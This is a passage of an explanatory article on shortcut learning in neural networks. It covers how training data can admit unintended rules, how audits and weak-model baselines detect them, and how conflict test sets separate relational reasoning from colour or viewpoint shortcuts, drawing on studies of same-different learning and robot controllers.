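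To show that such a network can solve the task, they built a solution by hand from four hidden neurons. Let s and t be the sums of the numbers in the two lists. The network computes

f = |s + t| − ρ·|s − t|

and answers "same" when f is positive. For two identical lists the second term vanishes, so the answer is right. For two different random lists, the probability of a right answer is (2/π)·arctan ρ, or about 94% when ρ is 10. This solution has the same structure as the absence detectors of the previous section. The sum keeps the output positive by default, and a difference between the lists suppresses it. A network can therefore use an absence to compute a relation, provided that what is absent is a difference between the objects.

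Rich training led to weights of this kind. According to Tong and Pehlevan's approximate formula, a richly trained network needs only five different training lists to reach about 97% accuracy on new ones, however long the lists are. For lazy training, they proved that the number of lists needed grows no faster than the square of their length. Richer training also did better on drawn pictures of random black-and-white patterns and of shapes made of five squares. The richest setting did worst at judging whether two photographs belonged to the same class, possibly because the network had overfitted.

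None of these tasks contained a planted shortcut like the red filler. Rich training can adapt a network's hidden neurons to detect red just as well as to compare objects. It therefore makes the relation easier to learn without favoring it over the shortcut.

A text task comes closer than the picture tasks to offering a choice between following a relation and simply counting. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, gave transformers a scrambled list of assignments such as "a = +1; d = −c; b = −a; c = b" and asked for the value of every variable. The natural method is to follow the chain from a = 1 to b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1. Counting is a quicker way to find the last variable and its value. The last variable is the only one that appears once, and its value is 1 if the list has an even number of minus signs and −1 if the number is odd.

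Transformers trained from random weights on chains of twelve variables got the last variable right before almost all the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks may have been counting minus signs. As accuracy on the last variable rose, accuracy on one of the early variables fell. Later, accuracy on the last variable dropped for a while and then improved together with the rest, which suggests that the networks had replaced the shortcut with a method that worked on the whole chain.

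Training on the sign task puts no such pressure on networks to change, because no other question depends on comparing heights. Zhang and colleagues removed most of that pressure by training networks only on the first five variables and the last. These networks did worse on variables in the middle of the chain than networks trained on the first five alone, even though the additional answers were correct.

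Transformers pretrained on ordinary text did not learn the last variable early. They already had components that linked repeated occurrences of the same symbol, which following a chain requires. Zhang and colleagues speculate that these networks learned the whole chain before they could learn the shortcut. This fits the calculation above, in which the network learns the rule with the stronger early signal. How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the network and on the alternatives. Deciding whether a count is odd or even was the hard feature for Lampinen and colleagues' networks, but here it was apparently easier than following twelve assignments.

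### Pigeons, people and missing features

Animal research gives a reason to doubt that a learner would settle on an absence rule. In Sainsbury's (1969) *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, pigeons had to tell apart two displays that were identical except that one had an extra feature. The birds learned the task if they got food for pecking at the display with the feature, but not if they got food for pecking at the one without it. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect. The absence rule in the sign task is the harder kind, because the answer is yes when red is missing.

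Monkeys and people show the effect as well as pigeons. McCoy and Yanko (1983), in *Feature-positive and feature-negative discrimination learning maintained by negative reinforcement in rhesus monkeys*, found it in monkeys that had to notice one red panel among green ones. A classroom demonstration in Tufts University's *Concepts* uses pairs of numbers. Most students find the rule within ten trials when a feature marks the correct choice, and almost none find it within twenty when the feature's absence marks it. The feature can even be a relation. McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986), in *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, showed adults cards with letters, and those for whom a matching pair meant "yes" needed fewer trials than those for whom it meant "no".

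Pigeons also seem to prefer colour to arrangement. In an experiment in *Production and perception rules underlying visual patterns*, eight pigeons learned to spot a tile of the wrong colour in a regular pattern, and they learned faster when the flaw signalled food than when the absence of a flaw did. Four of them also trained on patterns with a wrongly turned tile, but none learned to spot it in 165 sessions. If networks are like pigeons in this respect, the absence rule is easier to learn because it concerns colour, but harder because it concerns something missing.

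One explanation of the feature-positive effect is that animals attend to whatever best predicts food. The feature itself is the best predictor when its presence signals food, but when its absence does, the best predictor in view is the background, which is also there on trials without food. Hearst and Wolff (1989), in *Addition versus deletion as a signal*, tested whether this explanation was sufficient. They kept a green key lit throughout each session and signalled food to one group of pigeons by making a small white square appear, and to another by making it disappear, so both events were equally good predictors. In one condition, all seven pigeons in the appearance group made at least 90% of their pecks at the right time by the fourth day, compared with one of seven in the disappearance group. Presence therefore seems to have an advantage beyond how well it predicts food.

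That advantage has limits. Taylor (1975), in *Effects of feature size and pretraining on the feature-positive effect in pigeons*, used a black line on a white field. Pigeons learned faster with the line signalling food when it covered 0.5% of the display, but faster with its absence signalling food when it covered 7%. Looney and Griffin mention earlier work in which the effect also disappeared for some combinations of feature size and background size.

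None of the network experiments above tested for this asymmetry, and an ordinary classifier should not show it. One example is a network with separate outputs for "yes" and "no" whose starting weights come from the same random distribution. If the labels on all the training pictures are swapped, and the starting weights of the two outputs are swapped too, every step of training goes exactly as before, except that the outputs have changed places. Averaged over random starts, the network must therefore learn "yes if there is no red" exactly as fast as "yes if there is red". The same holds for a network with a single output if the weights in its last layer are as likely to start negative as positive, as in Tong and Pehlevan's experiments.

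A neuron may still need an extra ingredient, the positive potential, to detect an absence, but not every neuron does. Hesse and colleagues point out that if a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, one sign can represent a feature's presence and the other its absence.

The two answers are no longer symmetric when they start out unequal. Pigeons get food only for pecking, so pecking and holding back are not interchangeable. Soto and Wasserman's model of pigeon learning, in which errors in predicting reward adjust the connections between features and responses, does reproduce the feature-positive effect. The model has to learn to respond before it can learn to hold back. When photographs of people meant food, it could quickly learn to respond to their shared features, but when photographs without people meant food, it had to learn about each background separately. A language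 model that already favours "yes" or "no" could also learn the two versions of a task at different speeds, as could a system rewarded for only one response.

Animals' difficulty with missing features is therefore no reason to expect an ordinary image classifier to avoid the absence rule. The symmetry argument doesn't show that a classifier will prefer it to the presence rule either, because the two rules rely on different colours. One indirect reason to expect red to matter more is that Lampinen and colleagues found that networks represented a feature less strongly when it occurred in 10% of examples than when it occurred in 50%. In the sign task, red appears in half of the pictures, while green, yellow and purple would each appear in about 17% if the generator used them equally often.

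## Searching the training data for rules that would also work

A network can only learn a shortcut that its training pictures allow, so the search for shortcuts can begin before training. The first step is a data audit, in which someone writes down simple statements about each picture and measures how well each statement predicts the answer. The audit needs only the labels and a description of each picture's contents. If a program drew the pictures, it can also supply the descriptions, but people or an object detector must describe photographs.

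### Listing simple statements

The statements should cover whatever a network could detect without comparing the objects, including which colours and shapes occur, which do not, how many objects there are, and where each one lies. The auditor turns each statement into a rule, "yes if this is true, otherwise no" (or the reverse, if that does better), and counts how many answers the rule gets right.

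For the sign task, suppose the program uses green, yellow and purple equally often and draws the heights of the sign and the disc independently at random. The list then looks like this:

| Statement | Right answers if it alone decides |
|---|---|
| There is no red | 100% |
| There is green, yellow or purple | 100% |
| The sign is in the upper half | 75% |
| The disc is in the lower half | 75% |
| There is green | 67% |
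| The filler is in the upper half | 50% |
| There are three objects | 50% |

The two scores of 75% are harmless, even though they are well above 50%. If heights are spread evenly, a sign at a fraction u of the picture's height is above the disc with probability u, and the best guess from u alone is right 75% of the time on average. That would be true even if the program chose every filler at random. The auditor should therefore compare each score with what the same statement would score on data without a shortcut, not with 50%. "There is no red" would score 50% on such data, so its actual score of 100% is suspicious.

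Now suppose the program breaks the colour pattern in 200 of the 10,000 pictures. It puts a red filler in 100 pictures with the sign above and a green one in 100 pictures with the sign below:

| | No red in the picture | Red in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Sign above disc (correct answer: yes) | 4,900 pictures | 100 pictures |
| Sign below disc (correct answer: no) | 100 pictures | 4,900 pictures |

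The absence rule is now right for 9,800 pictures, or 98%. An auditor who looked only for perfect rules would drop it from the list, but a network may still rely on it because it is much easier than the relation. The exceptions are also useful as ready-made conflict pictures. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) describes an automatic search of this kind on a large collection of questions about photographs. The search looks for short rules that link words in the question and objects in the picture to an answer. The paper then uses each rule's counterexamples to test models.

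### Absences and "none of these"

The absence rule can also be written as "no if there is red, otherwise yes", and the auditor can list it in either form. But a list whose rules have no "otherwise" can miss it. If every rule starts from something in the picture, the list would include "red, so no", "green, so yes", "yellow, so yes" and "purple, so yes", but not the rule that the absence of red is enough for a yes. That rule decides the answer when the filler is orange.

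Absences matter even more when several features together predict the answer. Suppose the filler has one of ten colours when the sign is below the disc and one of ten other colours when it is above, and each colour occurs in 500 pictures. A rule that answers yes when none of the first ten colours is present is right every time, but testing one colour at a time would miss it. A rule that answers no for just one of the first ten colours and yes otherwise is right for the 500 pictures with that colour and the 5,000 with the sign above, or 55% of the total. All twenty single-colour rules score 55%, so an auditor who tested only those might well conclude that colour is harmless.

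Twenty colours can form more than a million groups, so nobody can check every "none of these" rule by hand. In a list that long, some rules may also fit the data by chance. If a dataset had only 20 pictures, a statement that was unrelated to the answer and true half the time would have about a one-in-a-million chance of fitting all of them, so a list of a million such statements would contain about one perfect rule by luck. With 10,000 pictures this is not a concern, but in small datasets a rule needs checking on pictures that weren't used to find it.

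### Fitting a small model to part of the data

A simple model can search through the groups automatically. In the twenty-colour example, a linear model can start from 1 and subtract 2 if any one of the first ten colours is present, which is the same arithmetic as in a neuron that encodes an absence. Ordinary fitting finds these weights, so nobody has to propose the group.

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to tests of visual understanding. They split a test's questions into five parts, train a language model on the text of four parts with the correct answers, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this so that each part is used once for scoring. The model receives no pictures or videos, so whatever it learns must come from patterns in the questions and answers.

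On VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, this training raised the model's score by 17.9 points. On CV-Bench, which uses still images, it raised the score by 13.1 points. One reason can be seen in the CV-Bench questions that ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that included them, and a bookcase was never the closer object in the 42 questions that included one. A model could answer nearly all of these questions from the objects' names, without judging the relation between them. For the bookcase questions, it would only have to pick the object that is not a bookcase.

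Brown and colleagues also measured how much a video model could gain from such patterns. They trained it on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's own templates:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the video | 36.7 | 57.1 | 20.4 |
| Without the video | 25.9 | 44.7 | 18.8 |

The model gained almost as much without the video as with it, so a 20-point gain on this test is weak evidence of better spatial understanding. The model may still have used the video when it had one.

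The score before training matters because a model may already be able to answer the questions. On MMMU, which requires a lot of specialist knowledge, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Training on the other questions lowered the language model's score by only 0.7 points. Brown and colleagues conclude that success without images on MMMU comes mostly from general knowledge rather than from regularities in the test.

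They also train a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose results are combined, on hand-chosen features. It trains in seconds and shows which features it relies on. For questions about an object's size, it relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object, since dishwashers, for example, hardly vary in size. Its score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8 when they kept all questions about the same scene in the same part of the data, so some of the apparent regularities were facts about particular scenes in the training data.

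A text-only model would score 50% on the sign task and reveal no problem, because every picture comes with the same question. Brown and colleagues note that no test of this kind can detect a regularity that involves the part of the input it leaves out. For the sign task, the small model therefore has to work on descriptions of the pictures. A decision tree given the filler's colour would need only one branch, "is there red?", to get every picture right.

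Descriptions that contain too much information can cause false alarms. If they include the heights of both the sign and the disc, a linear model can subtract one from the other and score 100% on data with no shortcut. The auditor can avoid this by giving the model only one object's height at a time.

### Hiding what the relation needs

Another approach is to remove the objects that the question is about and train a network on what remains. In the sign task, a network could still reach 100%, since the colour rules need neither the sign nor the disc. If the fillers were chosen randomly, it could not exceed 50%. Erasing only the sign would leave the height of the disc, which is enough for 75%. The erasure must also leave no trace, since a grey patch would show where the sign had been.

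This kind of test exposed a flaw in RAVEN, a well-known set of visual puzzles modelled on an intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing. The first eight panels follow rules, for instance that shapes get larger along each row, and the solver must choose the missing panel from eight candidates. Without the first eight panels there is nothing to reason about, and guessing gives 12.5%. Wu, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *The Scattering Compositional Learner*, hid those panels from two networks, CoPINet and their own SCL:

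| Network | With the eight panels | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | 91.4% | 95.0% |
| SCL | 91.6% | 12.2% |

CoPINet did slightly better when it could not see the puzzle. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work by Hu and others traced the flaw to the dataset's program, which generated the candidates in a way that made it possible to find the right one from the candidates alone.

Wrong answers can give away the right one. Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle, and the program makes each of the seven wrong answers by changing one property of it. Two get another shape, two another size and three another colour. Six of the eight candidates are then triangles, six are large and five are black, so choosing the most common shape, size and colour gives the right answer every time. The right answer is the only candidate without an unusual property, so detecting that absence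 is enough to solve a puzzle about relations.

Anyone who ran the test only with SCL would have missed the flaw. SCL combines each candidate with the eight panels and scores it separately from the other seven candidates, so it cannot detect which properties are common among them. This probably explains why its accuracy fell to chance. A low score without the relevant objects may therefore reflect the network's design rather than the quality of the data.

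Hu and colleagues also made a corrected version, Balanced-RAVEN, by generating the candidates differently. CoPINet scored 46.3% on it, and SCL scored 95.0%.

### Training a deliberately weak network

An auditor who doesn't know which part of a picture to hide can use an early method that Dagaev, Roads and colleagues proposed in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021). They train a network too simple for the intended task and suspect a shortcut if the simple network does nearly as well as a powerful one. They reason that a problem that took evolution millions of years and engineers decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution.

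They tried this on handwritten digits coloured so that the colour revealed the digit. The weak network was a softmax regression, which has no hidden layers and weights each pixel value. The strong network was a 56-layer convolutional network.

| Network | Trained and tested on coloured digits | Trained on coloured digits, tested on ordinary ones | Trained and tested on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
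| Weak | 0.970 | 0.617 | 0.908 |
| Strong | 0.999 | 0.384 | 0.996 |

On coloured digits, the weak network scored within 0.029 of the strong one, and Dagaev and colleagues treat such a small gap as a warning that the data may contain a shortcut. Both networks did rely on colour, since they did much worse without it, and the strong network did worse than the weak one. But the weak network also scored 0.908 on ordinary digits, which had no colours to exploit, so a high score alone is little evidence of a shortcut.

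The contrast was much clearer with photographs of 200 kinds of object. The weak network got 8.5% right on ordinary photographs and 70.1% after the researchers gave each kind its own texture. But that comparison requires a version of the data without the shortcut, which an auditor seldom has. Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that no simple procedure guarantees the right choice of weak network.

Relational questions make that choice harder because some relations are easy to compute. In a version of the sign task without fillers, all pixels are white, blue or black. A pixel's red value then shows whether it belongs to the sign, and its blue value minus its red value shows whether it belongs to the disc. A softmax regression could weight these values by height to compute the difference between the two objects' average heights, and so score 100% using the intended rule.

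A better detector for the sign task is the network described earlier that processes each pixel separately and averages the results. It provably cannot compute "above", so if it beats chance on a balanced set of new pictures, the colours must predict the answer. It would score 100% on the original data, 98% on the version with 200 exceptions and 50% with random fillers. It could not detect a shortcut based on location, such as a filler that always lies on the left when the answer is yes.

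### Counting the rules that fit

It is also possible to ask how many rules the data leave open. In the sign task, a rule that depends only on the relation and on the presence of red has to give an answer for each of four cells, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such rules. The original training pictures fill two cells and leave the answers in the other two free. Four rules therefore fit:

- the relation rule
- the absence rule
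- "yes if the sign is above and there is no red"
- "yes if the sign is above or there is no red"

Each empty cell doubles the number of rules that fit the training data. If the rules can also distinguish the four filler colours, four of the eight cells are empty, so 16 rules fit.

Researchers have developed this kind of count for neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network translates a picture into symbols and a fixed rule computes the answer from them. Training usually checks only the final answer, so the model can get it right with the wrong symbols, which is known as a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that reads two handwritten digits, which a fixed rule then adds. The training set has only two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. The network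 could read all four digits correctly, but it could also read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right.

With values from 0 to 9, there are ten ways to make 9 and six ways to make 5, so 60 readings fit the examples and 59 of them are wrong. Two more examples rule out all 59. Two 5s with the answer 10 force the network to read 5 correctly, and a 5 and a 3 with the answer 8 means it must also read 3 correctly. The original examples then determine the values of the 4 and the 2.

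The general count, which goes back to *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), works in the same way. Let g be the true symbols in a picture, let α be the way the network reads them, and let β be the fixed rule. A reading fits if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the training data. The number of unintended solutions is the number of readings that fit, minus the correct one.

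More data cannot always bring this number to zero. Suppose the network reads two binary digits and a rule then checks whether they differ. Even if the training set contains all four combinations, the network can confuse 00 with 11 and 01 with 10 without changing the answer. Each combination can therefore be read in two ways, which gives 2⁴ = 16 ways to read the full set, 15 of them unintended. If the network has to read each digit separately and in the same way, the only unintended reading swaps 0 and 1 throughout. The count therefore depends on the network's design as well as the data.

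A program called countrss can estimate such counts before anyone trains a model. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) instead checks whether the intended reading is the only one that fits, and proves that both problems are computationally hard in general. Its method needs explicit rules, so it does not cover ordinary networks, which learn everything from pictures and answers. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) comes closer by extending the count to models that must also learn the rule. It finds that learning the intended meanings is harder for these models.

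This count includes only rules that fit the training data perfectly. In the sign task with 200 exceptions, all four cells contain pictures, so only the relation rule fits perfectly. The number of unintended solutions is therefore zero, even though the absence rule is still right 98% of the time.

### Rules that an audit misses

An auditor can find only rules that someone thought to list or that a small model can express. A list of statements about lungs would not have included the metal token that revealed the hospital in the X-ray scans mentioned earlier. Other rules are missed because they depend on a combination of features. Suppose each picture in the sign task had a red or green filler and a yellow or purple border, and the answer was yes only for red with yellow and green with purple. Neither colour alone would predict the answer better than chance, but the two together would predict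 it perfectly.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built the same trap with text. The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that the two words together gave away the answer, but neither did alone. No model that sees only one of the sentences can detect this pattern.

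They also found a milder case in SNLI, a widely used dataset for this task. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, although the noun seemed useless to a human reader. Feng and colleagues argue that nobody can list every way to cheat, because anyone who could write all the necessary tests would already have rules that solve the task.

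A network doesn't necessarily use every rule that would work. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one language model on whole SNLI examples, which scored 91%, and another on the second sentence alone, which scored 70%. They then took examples that a simple model could get right and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. A model that relied only on the second sentence would have given its old answer every time and been wrong. The model trained on whole examples was right at least 76% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, and 42% of the time for the sixth, from "neither" to "follows".

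This result is less reassuring for the sign task. In SNLI, using the second sentence alone left 30% of the answers wrong, so the model could still reduce its training loss by also using the first. The absence rule gets no answers wrong in the original sign task and only 2% wrong in the version with exceptions.

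## Testing the model on pictures where the rules disagree

An audit shows which rules would work on the training data. To find out which of them a trained network follows, researchers need conflict pictures, on which the rules give different answers. They can produce these by changing the sign task's drawing program to choose the filler's colour independently of the heights.

### Four hundred pictures

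Suppose the designers draw 400 new pictures, 100 for each cell. The four rules that fit the original training data predict these answers:

| Rule | Sign above, no red | Sign below, red | Sign above, red | Sign below, no red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation rule | yes | no | yes | no |
| Absence rule | yes | no | no | yes |
| Yes if the sign is above and there is no red | yes | no | no | no |
| Yes if the sign is above or there is no red | yes | no | yes | yes |

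The first two columns are agreement pictures and the last two are conflict pictures. The presence rule gives the same answers as the absence rule in all four.

Suppose a network gets 194 of the 200 agreement pictures right but only 12 of the 200 conflict pictures. A network that compared heights would do about equally well on both. This one's answers match the filler's colour on 194 + 188 = 382 of the 400 pictures, so it is following the colour. Its overall score is 206 out of 400, or 51.5%, which looks like guessing, so the two kinds of picture need separate scores.

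A second network gets 194 agreement pictures and about 100 conflict pictures right. The counts for each cell help to explain this result. If nearly all the errors are on pictures with the sign above and a red filler, the network probably requires both conditions, the sign above and no red. If they are nearly all in the other conflict cell, either condition is enough for a yes. If the errors are evenly split, the network may be guessing when the rules conflict or weighing one rule against the other.

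The distance between the objects can help to distinguish guessing from weighing. Let h be the height of the sign minus the height of the disc, and suppose the network answers yes when

p·h + q·(1 − 2r) > 0

When the sign is above and the filler is red, this becomes p·h > q, so the network is right only when h is greater than q/p. Its accuracy on conflict pictures would rise with the distance between the objects, whereas a network that guesses would stay near 50%.

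Counts like these need a margin of error. If a network gets a share s of n pictures right, the usual 95% range is

s ± 1.96·√(s(1 − s)/n)

For 100 out of 200, this gives 43% to 57%. The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. For 0 out of 200 it gives a range of zero width, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96, it is

(s + z²/2n ± z·√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

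The range for the first network's accuracy is 93.6% to 98.6% on agreement pictures and 3.5% to 10.2% on conflict pictures. These ranges are so far apart that a much smaller test would have been enough. For example, 1 right answer out of 20 conflict pictures would give a range of 1% to 24%, which excludes guessing. The 12 conflict pictures that the network got right are weak evidence that it sometimes compares heights. If it followed colour but made random errors on 3% of pictures, its error rate on the agreement pictures, it would still get about 6 right.

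These ranges account only for random variation in the pictures. Another network, trained on the same data from different starting weights, might follow a different rule. Supporting a claim about a training method therefore requires training several networks and reporting the result for each one separately.

### Removing the filler

To tell the absence rule from the presence rule, the designers can erase the filler from 200 pictures, half of which have the sign above. The absence rule then gives yes for all 200, the presence rule gives no for all 200, and the relation rule gives yes for 100 and no for 100. Both colour rules score 50%, so the designers have to count the yes answers as well as the correct ones.

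This test cannot replace the conflict pictures. Like the relation rule, the rule "yes if the sign is above and there is no red" gives the right answer for every picture without a filler. A network that relies almost entirely on colour can also get all of these pictures right. Suppose its score is 4·(g − r) + 0.04·d, where g is 1 if there is green, yellow or purple, r is 1 if there is red, and d is 1 for above and −1 for below. With a filler, the colour term is 4 or −4 and decides the answer. Without one, the colour term is zero and the small relation term decides, so the network gets all 200 pictures right. It would still get every conflict picture wrong.

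### Changing one thing in a picture

The designers can edit the same picture in two ways instead of drawing separate pictures for each cell. They can recolour the filler or swap the heights of the sign and the disc. Only the swap changes the answer under the relation rule, and only the recolouring changes it under either colour rule.

Editing the same pictures makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a network answers yes to 97 of 100 pictures with the sign above and a green filler, and to 5 of the same 100 after the designers change the filler to red. The objects stay in the same places, so their positions cannot explain the difference. The designers can also check whether the objects were unusually far apart in the pictures where the answer did not change.

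Editing 100 scenes into all four combinations produces 400 pictures, but the four versions of a scene are not independent. If a scene is hard because the sign and the disc are at nearly the same height, it will be hard in all four versions. The margin of error should therefore be based on the 100 scenes.

The designers can separate the two colour rules by drawing a red square beside the green one, which changes the absence rule's answer but not the presence rule's.

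### How test pictures changed the view of same-different learning

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether networks can learn to judge sameness, largely because they used different tests. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, began with the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems about simple closed curves. They trained nine networks, with two to six convolutional layers each, on a million pictures for each problem. The networks learned many of the problems about position but did worse on those about sameness, barely beating chance on some.

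The SVRT problems also differ in the number and size of their shapes, which could have affected the results. Kim and colleagues therefore used the square patterns described at the start and labelled the same images for both kinds of problem. They varied the width of the patterns from 3 to 7 pixels, the width of the image from 30 to 180 pixels, and the number of patterns from two to six. They trained each network on 20 million images, with ten runs for each setting. They reasoned that if a network can learn to compare patterns, it should learn about as easily in a large image as in a small one.

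Every run learned the position problem, but on the sameness problem more than half of the runs never got above chance once images were wider than 60 pixels. Larger patterns did not make the problem harder to learn, even though far more patterns are possible at 7 by 7 pixels than at 3 by 3. Kim and colleagues inferred that the networks were learning a separate template for each arrangement of the two patterns instead of a general rule. They suggested that abstract visual reasoning may need feedback mechanisms such as attention and working memory, which these networks lacked.

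This experiment contained no conflict pictures. It also had no separate test set, because the program drew new training images throughout. It therefore measured how easily a network learned the task, which is only indirect evidence about the rule the network learned.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, disproved the broader claim that networks without feedback cannot solve these problems. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained on photographs. After further training on only 28,000 pictures per problem, it reached high accuracy on all 23 problems. With 1,000 pictures per problem, it still did worse on problems about sameness than on those about position. Funke and colleagues point out that people have a lifetime of visual experience, so this difference does not show that human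 vision works in a fundamentally different way.

But their test pictures came from the same program as the training pictures. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, kept the question the same but changed how the shapes looked. They trained ten copies of each network on the original curves and tested them on nine new families of pictures, including filled shapes, coloured outlines and arrows.

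They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "same" picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "different" one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ResNet-50 scored above 0.9 on new pictures of the original kind and above 0.8 on three similar families. It scored 0.7 or less on filled shapes, coloured outlines, arrows and the family called "lines". Training on all the families except one helped, but every network still did poorly on "lines" when that family was left out.

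In a later experiment, Puebla and Bowers trained networks on all ten families and tested them on four new ones. The networks did poorly on three of these, mostly because they called different shapes the same. One of the three, "connected squares", consisted of the shapes from "lines" with one horizontal line added. The networks had trained on "lines" and judged those shapes well, but the added line caused many errors, even though it did not affect whether the two shapes matched.

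Kim and colleagues had found that sameness became easy to learn when they put each pattern in its own image and processed the two images separately. Puebla and Bowers tried this with larger networks, which still did poorly on some new families of images. Separating the objects therefore does not ensure that a network learns a general rule.

In 2021, Puebla thought it "very unlikely" that convolutional networks would solve the problem by themselves, according to Nautilus. In the same article, Funke cautioned against concluding that such networks in general cannot learn the concept. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues found support for Funke's caution, using the same network designs as Kim and colleagues and the ten families from Puebla and Bowers. With ordinary training, the networks performed close to chance on most families, even on new pictures of the kinds they had trained on. With meta-learning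 on the same images, a six-layer network generalised to most of the families it had not seen.

The comparison with earlier work isn't quite even. In meta-learning, the network adjusts its weights using 4 to 10 labelled pictures from one family and then answers questions about three more. If the final test used the same format, the network received a few labelled examples of the new shapes, which Puebla and Bowers's networks did not. But a few examples would not be enough to teach a network sameness from scratch. The result therefore refutes the claim that small convolutional networks cannot learn a version of sameness that carries over to new shapes, but not the observation that they usually fail to do so with ordinary training.

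### A conflict test for sameness

Testing a network on new families of shapes can show that it fails to generalise, but not which rule it uses instead. To identify the rule, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks on pictures of two coloured, textured objects. The objects either matched in colour, texture and shape or differed in all three, so comparing colours alone would always give the right answer. The study's eight test sets each used a different combination of matching and differing properties.

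The tested networks were vision transformers. Some started from random weights, and others had already been trained on 400 million captioned pictures using a method called CLIP. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each network called "same". By the intended rule, this should be 100% when everything matches and 0% otherwise.

| What matches | Rule that compares only colour | Random start, trained on coloured shapes | CLIP, trained on coloured shapes | CLIP, trained on plain grey shapes |
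|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape | 0 | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Texture | 0 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Texture and shape | 0 | 16 | 9 | 24 |
| Colour | 100 | 86 | 12 | 0 |
| Colour and shape | 100 | 87 | 41 | 47 |
| Colour and texture | 100 | 96 | 89 | 2 |
| Everything | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The network that started from random weights closely followed the colour rule. The CLIP network trained on coloured shapes looked perfect on ordinary test pictures, but it called 89% of pairs with the same colour and texture but different shapes "same". Training on plain grey shapes reduced this to 2%. Both networks compare two objects, so they have learned a relation, but not exactly the intended one.

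The best result came from a CLIP transformer trained on black outlines, which have no colour or texture to compare. It scored 97.7% on handwritten characters, 99.1% on coloured shapes and 96.7% on photographs of objects. CLIP transformers also got 80% to 90% right on computer-drawn 3D scenes, where the two copies of an object could face different ways and so differ pixel by pixel. A CLIP transformer trained on the coloured shapes scored 100% on photographs but only 50% on outlines.

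These figures are medians of five runs. For the transformer trained on outlines, one of the five did substantially worse on the other kinds of picture. Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, added that Tartaglini and colleagues used the picture families from the 2022 study but left out four of the hardest. Some networks can clearly judge sameness well beyond their training pictures, but this evidence does not show that they can do so for every kind of shape.

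### Separating shortcuts from other failures

In a yes-or-no task, every wrong answer on a conflict picture matches the shortcut's answer, even if the network got it wrong for another reason. Tasks with more possible outcomes make it easier to tell shortcut errors from other errors. In Park and colleagues' experiment with four shapes and four textures, for example, an error could match the misleading texture or neither cue.

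The robot study from October 2026, *When Listening Becomes Easier*, measures this difference directly. In one experiment, simulated robots learned two tasks that involved picking up a bowl from different places. The irrelevant cue was the camera's viewpoint, which differed between the two tasks in training. The researchers swapped the viewpoints in the test. They counted an attempt as a shortcut if the gripper, when it first closed, was nearer to the bowl location that went with the viewpoint than to the one in the instruction. The shortcut rate is the share of all swapped trials that were counted as shortcuts.

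| Controller | Success with original viewpoints | Success with swapped viewpoints | Shortcut rate | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34% | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

The failure rates with swapped viewpoints were all between 90% and 100%, but the causes were very different. π0 went for the wrong bowl location in almost every trial, whereas SmolVLA never did. SmolVLA still failed far more often than with the original viewpoints, so the swap must have disrupted something other than its choice of task. A reader who saw only the success rates might conclude that both controllers had learned the same shortcut.

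The figures are averages of three training runs, with 80 swapped trials in each. For SmolVLA-VLM, the shortcut rate averaged 17%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. One run near 50% and two near zero would give about these figures, so the average may not be close to the rate in any single run.

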